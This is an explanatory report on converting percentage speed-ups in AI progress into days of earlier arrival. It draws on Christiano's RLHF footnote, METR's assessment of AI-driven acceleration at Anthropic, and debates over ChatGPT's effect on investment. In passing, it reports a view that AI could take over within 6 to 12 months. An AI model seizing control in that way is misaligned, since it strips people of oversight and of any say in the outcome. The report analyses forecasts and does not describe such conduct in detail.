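# How much a small speed-up in AI progress shortens timelines, and when an acceleration counts as large

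## What is being estimated

An AI timeline is the time remaining until artificial intelligence reaches some stated level of ability, or a probability distribution over that time. People who work on AI safety often argue about whether a piece of research, a product or a company has shortened it. A technique that makes AI systems more useful can attract money and talent, and so speed up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to control. Its developers may answer that they moved the date by days. The effects in dispute are usually fractions of a percent. A newer argument concerns a far larger effect: the help that AI tools now give to people building the next AI systems.

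Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated how much he had sped up AI progress himself. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. In a footnote to a later essay defending that work, he guessed "wildly" that his part in RLHF and in early language models put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI progress, though not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by "a few tenths of a percent during this period" and had "perhaps cut down timelines to powerful AI by a few days", though he saw room for debate in either direction. He said this was in some sense "a big acceleration" and that it would be wrong to write it off. But he did not think that "accelerating a ChatGPT-style wakeup by a week" was a major harm. He considered it plausibly positive,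 and losing a week in 2018 meant losing little work on reducing AI risk.

The footnote addresses three questions that are easy to confuse: how much faster progress ran, how much sooner the milestone arrives as a result, and whether the change matters. A reader can accept the estimate of a few tenths of a percent but doubt the estimate of a few days, or accept both and still consider a few days significant. The few days also refer to a different event from the week. The few days refer to the arrival of powerful AI, and the week refers to when the public and the industry noticed what language models could do.

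### Timelines and milestones

"Powerful AI" is too vague to put a date on, so forecasters define narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the automated coder in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather let its human programmers go than stop using AI to write code. In November the group shifted its focus to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The group also defines a still later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all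 cognitive tasks.

The older term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no settled meaning. The AI Futures Project uses it in its charts for top-expert-dominating AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. A system could meet the newspaper's definition years before the forecasters' one, because it would only have to beat ordinary people at most tasks rather than top experts at virtually all of them. Other writers have events in mind rather than levels of ability. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists several, including the time until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead.

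A forecast also depends on a condition, which readers tend to omit when they repeat the date. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or agreed slowdown. Someone who expects a pause could accept all of the group's reasoning and still predict a later year.

### Where progress comes from

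Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the capability of AI systems as the product of training compute, the computation used to train a model, and "compute multipliers", improvements in algorithms and architecture that get more out of the same computation. This product is effective compute. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas for new multipliers, so labour and experiment compute are both inputs to better algorithms.

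Data is harder to account for. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, guesses that treating data separately would lengthen timelines a little, at least where synthetic data cannot fully replace real data. Investment affects all of these inputs because it funds chips and staff. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a feedback loop in which revenue buys compute. A product that sells well can therefore speed up AI progress even if it contains no new ideas. Todd reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026.

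AI progress depends on several inputs, so speeding up one of them speeds up overall progress by less. Suppose that better algorithms and more training compute each account for half of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms so that the two factors add. If algorithms then improve 1% faster while training compute grows as before, overall progress is only 0.5% faster. To double the pace of overall progress, algorithms alone would have to improve three times as fast as before. If their share were two thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast (own arithmetic). Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, for a doubling that comes entirely from software.

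Measures of AI speed-up can differ widely even within one laboratory, as they do at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. On his assumptions, which colleagues at the evaluation nonprofit METR dispute, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimates that the company's overall progress has sped up by a factor of about 2. These figures don't contradict one another, because the first measures coding, the next two measure a person's whole output, and the last measures the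 laboratory's progress, which also depends on computing power and other inputs. But METR regarded the figure of 12 as very weak evidence, since it came from informal polls that staff answered with little effort.

### A faster pace and a one-off gain

Suppose a laboratory publishes a method that others would have found a month later, and everyone then works at the old rate. The field is up to a month ahead, and the lead grows no further. This one-off gain is naturally measured by the time others would have needed to make the same progress. A tool that makes researchers faster year after year changes the pace instead, so the lead keeps growing for as long as the tool makes a difference. A percentage describes a pace, and converting it to a number of days requires knowing how long that pace lasted.

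Christiano supplied that information when he wrote "during this period". He left OpenAI at the start of 2021. Any speed-up he caused while there became a one-off gain once the effect ended, and that gain could then persist, shrink or lead to further gains.

The same distinction applies on a larger scale to METR's findings on Anthropic. According to METR's report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. That puts it about a year ahead of its old trend. If it returned to its old pace tomorrow, it would stay about a year ahead, but if it kept up the doubled pace, it would gain another year every year (own arithmetic, assuming the old trend would otherwise have continued).

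That assumption is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Every estimate of a speed-up contains one. For a single researcher or technique, the counterfactual has to include the people who would have done the same work later. If it leaves them out, a contribution that only brought an invention forward by a month gets credit for the whole invention.

### How fast progress runs now

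The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one of the two measures that dominate current discussion, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the frontier score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. In the group's model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in compute. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, finds a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to check.

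METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a human needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before November. On 20 November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind coding. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. The update also describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure.

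A contribution of the size Christiano guessed would be too small to show up in either measure. At today's pace, a 0.3% speed-up would add 0.045 points a year to the ECI, or take about nine hours off a four-month doubling time (own arithmetic). Estimating it requires an argument about how much of total progress one person's work made up and who would have done that work otherwise.

The acceleration at Anthropic is large enough to look for in the data, but estimates of its size vary widely. METR examined the company for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR puts the acceleration at a factor of about 2, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. Other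 ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

The estimate depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could argue from public models alone for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but the unreleased models make that reading untenable. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR found most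 informative. The factor of 2 is therefore a serious estimate of benchmark progress at one company, but it does not measure the whole field. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a pace 1.7 times the historical one from AI's help alone.

### How far forecasts differ

The METR report abruptly moved forecasts earlier. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures authors, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In November all the authors expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their separate methods agree less closely than these forecasts suggest. The median for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027 when they keep only the model runs that match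 METR's estimate of today's acceleration, but mid-2028 when they extrapolate from what staff say about their own productivity.

Others accept the direction of the update but not its full size. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the basis of the short forecasts. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had predicted. His evidence is directly relevant to whether benchmark progress carries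 over to research, though it comes from companies other than the one METR examined.

A lasting speed-up acts on whatever time remains, so the long tail of these distributions matters as well. In August Brendan Halstead, who also signed the November forecast, still gave a 20% chance that even the automated coder would arrive only after January 2035, more than eight years from November 2026. The two medians for the superhuman AI researcher, February 2027 and mid-2028, are three and about 20 months from that date, so the choice between them alone changes an answer in days about sixfold (own arithmetic).

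## Converting a percentage into days

Converting a percentage speed-up into days requires assumptions about how long the speed-up lasts, how far away the milestone is, and whether progress would have quickened anyway because investment and computing power keep growing. The last assumption can change the result more than sevenfold, but people who quote a number of days rarely state it.

### A speed-up that lasts until the milestone

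If something makes the whole field 1% faster from today until a milestone that would otherwise be ten years away, each part of the remaining work takes 1/1.01 of the time it would have taken. The whole path therefore takes 1/1.01 of ten years, and the milestone arrives about 36 days early. If the milestone were only two years away, the same speed-up would save about 7 days (own arithmetic).

In symbols, let F be the level that AI has reached and φ(F) the pace at that level. The time to the milestone is T = ∫ dF/φ(F), which adds up the times for all the short stretches. A lasting speed-up s raises the pace to (1+s)·φ(F) and so divides every one of those times by 1+s:

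time saved = T − T/(1+s) = T·s/(1+s)

A 1% speed-up removes the same share of the remaining time whether progress is steady, exponential or almost flat until the final month. The derivation makes one assumption, that the pace depends only on the level already reached. A faster field reaches every level at an earlier date, so the formula fails if the date itself also affects the pace.

For small speed-ups, T·s is a close enough estimate of the time saved. For large ones it is much too high. Doubling the pace (s = 1) saves half of the remaining time, but T·s would put the milestone at today. The exact formula, T·s/(1 + s), also works for slowdowns. If the pace halves (s = −0.5), the result is −T, so the wait becomes twice as long.

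### A speed-up that ends, and a single jump

If the speed-up lasts for a period D and ends before the milestone arrives, the field makes as much progress in that period as it would otherwise have made in (1+s)·D. It then returns to its old pace, so it reaches the milestone s·D earlier. A 1% speed-up that lasts one year therefore saves 3.7 days, whether the milestone is two years away or ten (own arithmetic).

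This rule applies to Christiano's two guesses in the footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a speed-up of a few tenths of a percent and a gain of a few days. A speed-up of 0.2% to 0.4% over the four years from 2017 to 2020 saves 3 to 6 days (own arithmetic). The two guesses are therefore consistent if the speed-up ended when he left OpenAI and the field kept the whole gain afterwards.

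A one-off gain, such as a newly published method, saves the time that others would have needed to make the same progress. Rohin Shah, who has worked on AI alignment at DeepMind, stated this rule for exponential growth in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post arguing against speeding up AI capabilities. The rule also holds whenever the pace of progress depends only on the level reached, because after the jump the field goes through the same levels at the same speeds, only sooner.

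The rule is easy to misapply on a graph because people tend to compare the curves' heights. Another commenter on the same post considered a jump that instantly doubles AI capability. On an exponential curve, capability is then twice as high at every later date, and the absolute gap between the curves keeps growing. But the milestone comes only one doubling time sooner. The timeline shift is the horizontal distance between the curves, which stays constant. By the same logic, a jump that brings arrival forward from 15 years to 10 contains five years of everyone's work, so it is not small.

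The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same idea to human progress in general. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he writes that if people advanced progress by a year, they might expect to reach each later milestone a year earlier. His summary of that chapter lists "advancements" and "speed-ups" as separate ways to alter the long-term future.

### When money and computing power grow anyway

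So far nothing has depended on the calendar. But factories deliver more chips each year, investors supply more money and universities train more researchers, and much of this would happen whether or not AI had just become 1% better. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economics paper on how a regulator could slow a leading laboratory, gives this a convenient form. The pace is a product of two factors. One is how productive research is at the current level of AI, and the other is research capacity, which depends on the computing power put into research and grows with time:

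dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

K is the laboratory's total computing power, and x is the share it spends on research into new capabilities. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the pace rises when research computing power rises by 1%. In the paper's scenario, K doubles every six months and ε is 0.5, so quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same equation and states that research capacity therefore doubles every year. He calls the scenario illustrative and does not claim to have estimated its numbers.

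With capacity growing at a rate g, the pace becomes φ(F)·e^(gt). Dividing by φ(F) and adding up both sides gives ∫ dF/φ(F) = (e^(gT) − 1)/g. The left side is the work between today's level and the milestone, and it is the same with or without a speed-up. With a lasting speed-up, the field finishes that work at an earlier time T′, where (1+s)·(e^(gT′) − 1)/g equals the same amount. Solving for the difference between T and T′ gives:

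time saved = [ln(1+s) − ln(1 + s·e^(−gT))]/g

The second logarithm shrinks toward zero as T grows, so the saving can never exceed ln(1+s)/g. If capacity doubles every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69 per year, and a 1% speed-up saves at most 5.2 days. Over ten years, it saves almost exactly 5.2 days, compared with 36 days without outside growth (own arithmetic).

When capacity doubles every year, it grows by 1% in 5.2 days. A field with a 1% boost therefore has the capacity it would otherwise have had 5.2 days later, and it keeps that lead for as long as the boost lasts. But it has not made the progress of those 5.2 days, so it arrives at most 5.2 days early. Gan uses the same equivalence between a factor and a delay for another purpose. In his scenario, a laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much computing power by then, so it can follow its original research path exactly with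 one eighth of that power instead of one half.

The table shows how many days a lasting speed-up saves, first without outside growth and then with research capacity that doubles every year. The figures are this report's own calculations, using years of 365.25 days.

| Speed-up | No outside growth, 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left | Capacity doubles yearly, 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
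|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 18 | 36 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 35 | 87 | 174 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| 20% | 122 | 304 | 609 | 70 | 93 | 96 |
| 100% | 365 | 913 | 1,826 | 248 | 349 | 365 |

Outside growth in capacity limits how much time a speed-up can save, whereas without it the saving keeps increasing with the length of the wait. For a small speed-up, the saving reaches half of its limit after one doubling of capacity, three quarters after two, and 97% after five. Even a permanent doubling of the pace can't save more than a year, because the field would have reached the same capacity a year later anyway.

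A one-off gain shrinks as the field's capacity grows for other reasons. Suppose a new method saves the field a month of work at its current capacity. Two years later, with four times the capacity, the field could do that work in about a week, so a milestone reached then arrives about a week early. The pass-through, the share of the early gain that is left at arrival, is capacity when the gain was made divided by capacity at arrival, or e^(−gT) for a gain made today. With five years to go at the same growth rate, it is 1/32, and the month shrinks to about a day (own arithmetic). A temporary speed-up behaves like a series of small one-off gains, each of which shrinks from the day the field makes it.

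This ratio should include only the part of the pace that comes from outside the field's own progress. In Gan's scenario, research speed rises 28-fold in the 18 months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Better models account for a factor of 10 and growing computing power for the remaining 2.8. Only the 2.8 counts, because a field that is ahead also gets the better models sooner. A month gained at the start is therefore worth about 11 days at the end (30 divided by 2.8), whereas dividing by the full 28 would wrongly give about one day (own arithmetic).

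### Choosing between the two calculations

The choice of calculation depends on whether chips, money and trained people would also arrive sooner. If the whole field had tomorrow the methods and models it would otherwise have had a month later, and these supplies were also a month ahead, the formula T·s/(1+s) would apply. If the supplies still arrived on their original dates, the calculation would have to include outside growth, and the gain would be smaller.

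In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano attributed much of AI progress to gradually growing investment, progress in computing power, people training up in the field and companies building products. He wrote that more impressive AI can speed up these processes, but that they also simply take time. He therefore thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the overall timeline forward by only half a year, though others dispute this estimate.

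The opposite view rests on the feedback loop in which revenue buys computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for data. To the extent that investment follows capability, its growth belongs in φ(F) and doesn't erode an early gain. But the paper notes that AI companies still finance most of their spending from outside investors rather than revenue. Those investors respond to capability too, but also to interest rates and to one another.

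Data on past technologies could in principle show how much of an early gain survives. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, described a first attempt to check this in a comment under the same post as Christiano's. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to leave the percentage rate of later progress unchanged, which he saw as a reason to be cautious about the idea that progress now means slower progress later. This is weak evidence, since he called the work "super preliminary" and said it used a small, probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics.

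The quantity g measures how much faster the field would cover the same stretch of progress with next year's resources. It can't be read off a chart of AI progress, because research gets harder as a field advances. A field can need ever more researchers and computing power just to keep improving at the same rate, and Cunningham and colleagues note that this has been the pattern from agriculture to semiconductors. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 15 points or so a year, but this doesn't show that g is zero, since progress can stay steady while inputs triple every year.

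The growth of those resources gives a rough range. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In their calculation, they assume that research effort triples each year. If all of that growth came from outside and the pace responded one for one, g would be 1.1 per year and a lasting 1% speed-up could save at most 3.3 days. With an elasticity of 0.5, as in Gan's scenario, the maximum would be 6.6 days. If feedback drove half of that slower growth, the maximum would be about 13 days (own arithmetic).

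Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume the most calendar-driven case. In their model, the computing power that companies spend on experiments is the only input to better algorithms. After a disturbance, algorithmic progress returns to the rate set by computing power, with a half-life that they put at a matter of months, so a one-off gain in algorithms would fade quickly. But the model excludes by assumption the effect that now interests forecasters most, which is AI speeding up research through its own work. It therefore fits a world where AI does little research better than it fits the present one.

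Their paper also distinguishes two kinds of 1% increase. Raising computing power by 1%, once and permanently, puts the field a few days ahead. Raising the *growth rate* of computing power by 1% has a much larger effect, because the difference accumulates. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of computing power, so the formula T·s/(1+s) applies to a change in the growth rate of computing power that starts now. With OpenAI's own projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028, the model's date for AI that completes month-long tasks half of the time moved from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate on such tasks, the delay was seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach it falls in the slow period.

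The choice of formula matters less when the milestone is close. The AI Futures Project's two medians for the superhuman AI researcher are about three and 20 months away. For the nearer date, a lasting 1% speed-up saves 0.9 days without outside growth and 0.8 days if capacity doubles every year. For the later date, it saves 6 and 3.6 days (own arithmetic). Over ten years, the choice of formula matters more than whether the speed-up is 1% or 5%.

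### From a single date to a probability distribution

Most forecasters spread their probability over many possible dates. The conversion applies to each date separately, and the results can then be combined. The forecast's median and mean usually shift by different amounts.

If a milestone is equally likely to arrive 1, 2, 3, 6 or 18 years from now, the median arrival time is 3 years and the mean is 6, because the one late date pulls the mean up. Without outside growth, a lasting 1% speed-up shortens each of these times by the same proportion, so the median falls by 11 days and the mean by 22. AI timelines typically have a long tail of late dates, so someone who reports the shift in the mean will give a larger number than someone who reports the shift in the median, even for the same forecast and speed-up. If the milestone might never arrive, the mean doesn't exist and only the median can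 be used.

Outside growth almost removes the difference between the shift in the median and the shift in the mean. If capacity doubles every year, no arrival date can move by more than 5.2 days, however late it is, and the nearest dates move least because the speed-up has little time to act. In the same example, the median shifts by 4.6 days and the mean by 4.3 (own arithmetic). A one-off gain without outside growth moves every date, and therefore the median and the mean, by the same amount.

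For some purposes the number of days is less useful than the change in the chance that AI arrives by a given date, such as the end of a treaty negotiation or the completion of a safety project. If every possible arrival moves a week earlier, the chance of arrival by the deadline rises by the probability originally assigned to the week after it. For example, if AI has a 15% chance of arriving in the coming year, spread evenly, and the same chance per week just afterwards, a one-week shift adds 15/52, or about 0.3, percentage points to the chance of arrival within the year.

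A constant risk gives nearly the same figure as an even spread. Forecasters often work with a hazard, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. As Gan explains, a cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a 15% chance within a year corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.163. If the hazard is constant, a week adds 0.31 percentage points to the probability at the start of the year and 0.26 points at the end, because by then there is a 15% chance that the event has already happened (own arithmetic).

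The effect is larger when a forecast puts a lot of probability in a short period. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. If those 60 points were spread evenly over the 32 months to the deadline, each week would account for about 0.4 points. If half of them fell in the final year, each week of that year would account for about 0.6 points (own arithmetic).

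For a lasting speed-up, the shift in days grows with the time to the deadline. If a field runs faster by a fraction s, then after t years it has made the progress that would otherwise have taken (1+s)·t years. A 1% speed-up is therefore equivalent to extending a one-year deadline by 3.7 days or a ten-year deadline by 37 days. If the forecast gives a 15% chance of arrival per year around the one-year deadline, the extra 3.7 days add 0.15 percentage points to the chance of arrival by the deadline. If it gives only 5% per year around the ten-year deadline, the extra 37 days still add 0.5 points, more than three times as much (own arithmetic, without outside growth).

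### Common errors

Speeding up one input speeds up overall progress by a smaller amount, and the easiest error is to treat the two as equal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. They also use a standard result from economics that, if companies spend their money efficiently, a 1% increase in an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. So 1% more researchers means 0.33% more research effort. If algorithms improve in proportion to research effort and account for half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress is only 0.17% faster. Over ten years without outside growth, that saves 6 days, whereas treating 1% more researchers as 1% faster progress would give 36 (own arithmetic). This method works only for small changes. If the number of researchers grows tenfold without more computing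 power, the extra people will be waiting for machines, and each additional 1% of researchers will add less to research effort.

Converting a percentage increase in investment into days requires the same care. In a comment on his essay, Christiano guessed that if ChatGPT had raised total investment in AI by 2–5%, this could bring AGI forward by one to two weeks. He would expect less than a week if the increase applied to a single year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and ten years remaining, a lasting increase of 2–5% would bring AGI forward by 36 to 88 days without outside growth, and by 5 to 13 days if capacity doubles every year (own arithmetic). His one to two weeks are close to the second range. He didn't publish a model, but he said the result depends on how fast investment is growing, how much of that growth comes from outside, and how quickly returns diminish.

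Many other estimates go wrong on his distinction between speeding up one year and speeding up every year. A product launch may raise investment for a year, after which spending returns to its previous path. Treating that as a permanent increase multiplies the effect by the number of years until the milestone. With ten years to go, a 1% speed-up that ends after one year saves 3.7 days, but treating it as permanent gives 36. The reverse mistake is less common but just as large. If researchers keep using a tool, an estimate that counts only its first year misses most of the effect. If the tool also keeps improving, the speed-up grows, and a constant s no longer describes it.

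The last error is using the wrong baseline. T in the formulas is the time that would remain *without* the speed-up, but most forecasts extrapolate recent trends, which already include it. Suppose a milestone lies 30 points above today's frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is two years away at the recent trend of 15 points a year. If AI tools made progress 20% faster throughout the period forecasters used to measure that trend, the 15 points a year already includes their effect. Dividing the two years by 1.2 to get 20 months would count it twice.

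Without the tools, the pace would be 12.5 points a year and the milestone would be 2.4 years away, so the tools save 0.4 years, or nearly five months. In general, if T already includes the speed-up, the saving is T·s instead of T·s/(1+s). The two formulas give almost the same result for a 1% speed-up but differ by a factor of two when the pace doubles. For example, if the trend puts a milestone two years away and half of the present pace comes from AI's help, that help saves two years, whereas T·s/(1+s) would give one (own arithmetic, without outside growth).

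## How large one contribution was: RLHF and ChatGPT

In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to give answers the reward model scores highly.

The first step in estimating how far a contribution like this moved AI forward is to identify what it changed, such as algorithms or investment. The second is to estimate how large that change was compared with the total. The third is to subtract what other people would have done anyway, and the last is to convert the remainder into days. The conversion is the easy part in this case, and most of the disagreement is about the size of the change and what would have happened without it.

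The estimate also depends on which event is removed from history. If Christiano had never joined OpenAI, others might still have developed RLHF. If nobody had developed RLHF, OpenAI could still have released a chatbot. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, it would still have had GPT-4, its next large model. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

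### One researcher's share

Christiano's footnote covers only his own work, which includes early language models as well as RLHF. His two guesses are consistent, since a speed-up of 0.2% to 0.4% over about four years saves 3 to 6 days. His ranking of himself allows another check. If each of the 100 people who most accelerated AI had sped it up by 0.2% to 0.4%, together they would account for 20% to 40% of progress. People near the top of the list would add more, but some progress would still be left for the thousands who aren't on it. A guess of 3% would have failed this check, because 100 such people would account for three times as much progress as there was (own arithmetic).

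His essay also gives reasons to expect a small share. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the field, they weren't trying to speed it up, and adding more people to a field at the same time brings diminishing returns. He also didn't develop RLHF alone. By his account, his manager at the time, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback instead of simulated feedback. Geoffrey Irving started the larger team that applied the method to language models, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into products.

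### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

In the essay, published in early 2023 soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT's success made this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

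Christiano rejected the figure at first. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would soon have noticed their mistake anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars were invested earlier than they would have been, and how much earlier.

He then asked how much total investment Habryka had in mind. Habryka guessed $200–500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion in startups and new organisations and the rest inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought investment varied by about 50% between years and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, was due to products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which he considered reasonable for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

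Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment. Counted that way, the total was $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano was "probably happy to agree" to that. From this percentage, he estimated that the rise in investment would bring AGI one to two weeks earlier, or less than a week earlier if the rise lasted one year. He also thought ChatGPT had sped things up in other ways, and estimated that without its release AGI would arrive one to four weeks later.

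Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, so he multiplied its effect by about 3 to 5. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He described his estimate as a good bit higher than Christiano's, but not enormously far from it.

### The assumptions behind the weeks

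Neither of them published a model. The following reconstruction shows what they would have had to assume (own arithmetic throughout).

Suppose ChatGPT permanently raised by 2% to 5% an input that would have tripled every year anyway. That input would normally take 6.6 days to grow by 2% and 16 days to grow by 5%, so the increase puts it about 1 to 2.3 weeks ahead of schedule, close to Christiano's one to two weeks.

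Diminishing returns to the input don't affect this result if AGI is many years away. They make the extra 2% to 5% less valuable, but they also make each year's ordinary growth less valuable, and the two effects cancel. If the input grows at rate k and the elasticity is ε, a rise of u multiplies the pace by (1+u)^ε, while ordinary growth raises the pace at the rate g = εk. The most time that the rise can save is

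ε·ln(1+u)/(εk) = ln(1+u)/k

and ε drops out. The growth rate of the input does matter, and it depends on what one measures. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, capital spending by five large technology companies has grown by 70% a year since early 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, also according to Epoch AI.

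| Growth of the input per year | Days saved by 2% more | Days saved by 5% more |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (capital spending) | 14 | 34 |
| 2.5-fold (new AI chips) | 8 | 19 |
| 3-fold (the assumption above) | 7 | 16 |
| 5-fold (frontier training compute) | 4 | 11 |

The growth of new chips is the best measure for this question. Spending grows more slowly than the computing power it buys, because chips improve. Training compute grows faster than the supply of chips, partly because leading laboratories have taken a growing share of that supply. With 2.5-fold growth, Christiano's one to two weeks would become a little over one week to nearly three weeks.

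If investment rose by 2% to 5% for only one year, and progress rose one for one with it, that would bring AGI forward by 7 to 18 days. Christiano's answer was less than a week, so he must have assumed diminishing returns or expected some of the gain to disappear before AGI arrived. With an elasticity of 0.5, the range falls to 4 to 9 days. The elasticity would have to be less than about 0.4 for the whole range to fall below a week.

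Habryka's multiplier turns one to two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. To reach his figure of 8 to 16 weeks, the racing scenarios would have to add about five or six weeks on average. A 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years would be enough. His figure is therefore an average that a few extreme cases can raise substantially, and the most likely shift could be several weeks smaller.

Some multiplier is reasonable. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to organisations other than the leading laboratories, so a dollar spent at a leading laboratory probably does more than average to bring AGI closer. But if only money aimed at AGI counts, multiplying by 3 to 5 is equivalent to counting only a fifth to a third of the $200–500 billion. Starting from a smaller total already gives a larger percentage, so applying the multiplier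 as well would make the same adjustment twice.

The total may have been too high. Another commenter calculated that if four big companies each invested $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, at companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees. This commenter guessed that the major companies together invested about $50 billion. Epoch AI's spending figures also suggest a total below Habryka's upper estimates. They show a fourfold rise to nearly half a trillion dollars, which implies that the five companies started at somewhat over $100 billion a year for everything from warehouses to data centres. If the total was $50 billion, $10 billion would be 20% of it. With threefold growth, that is worth almost nine weeks without any multiplier. But it is harder to believe that one product raised spending by 20% than by 2% to 5%.

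### Whether supervised training would have done as well
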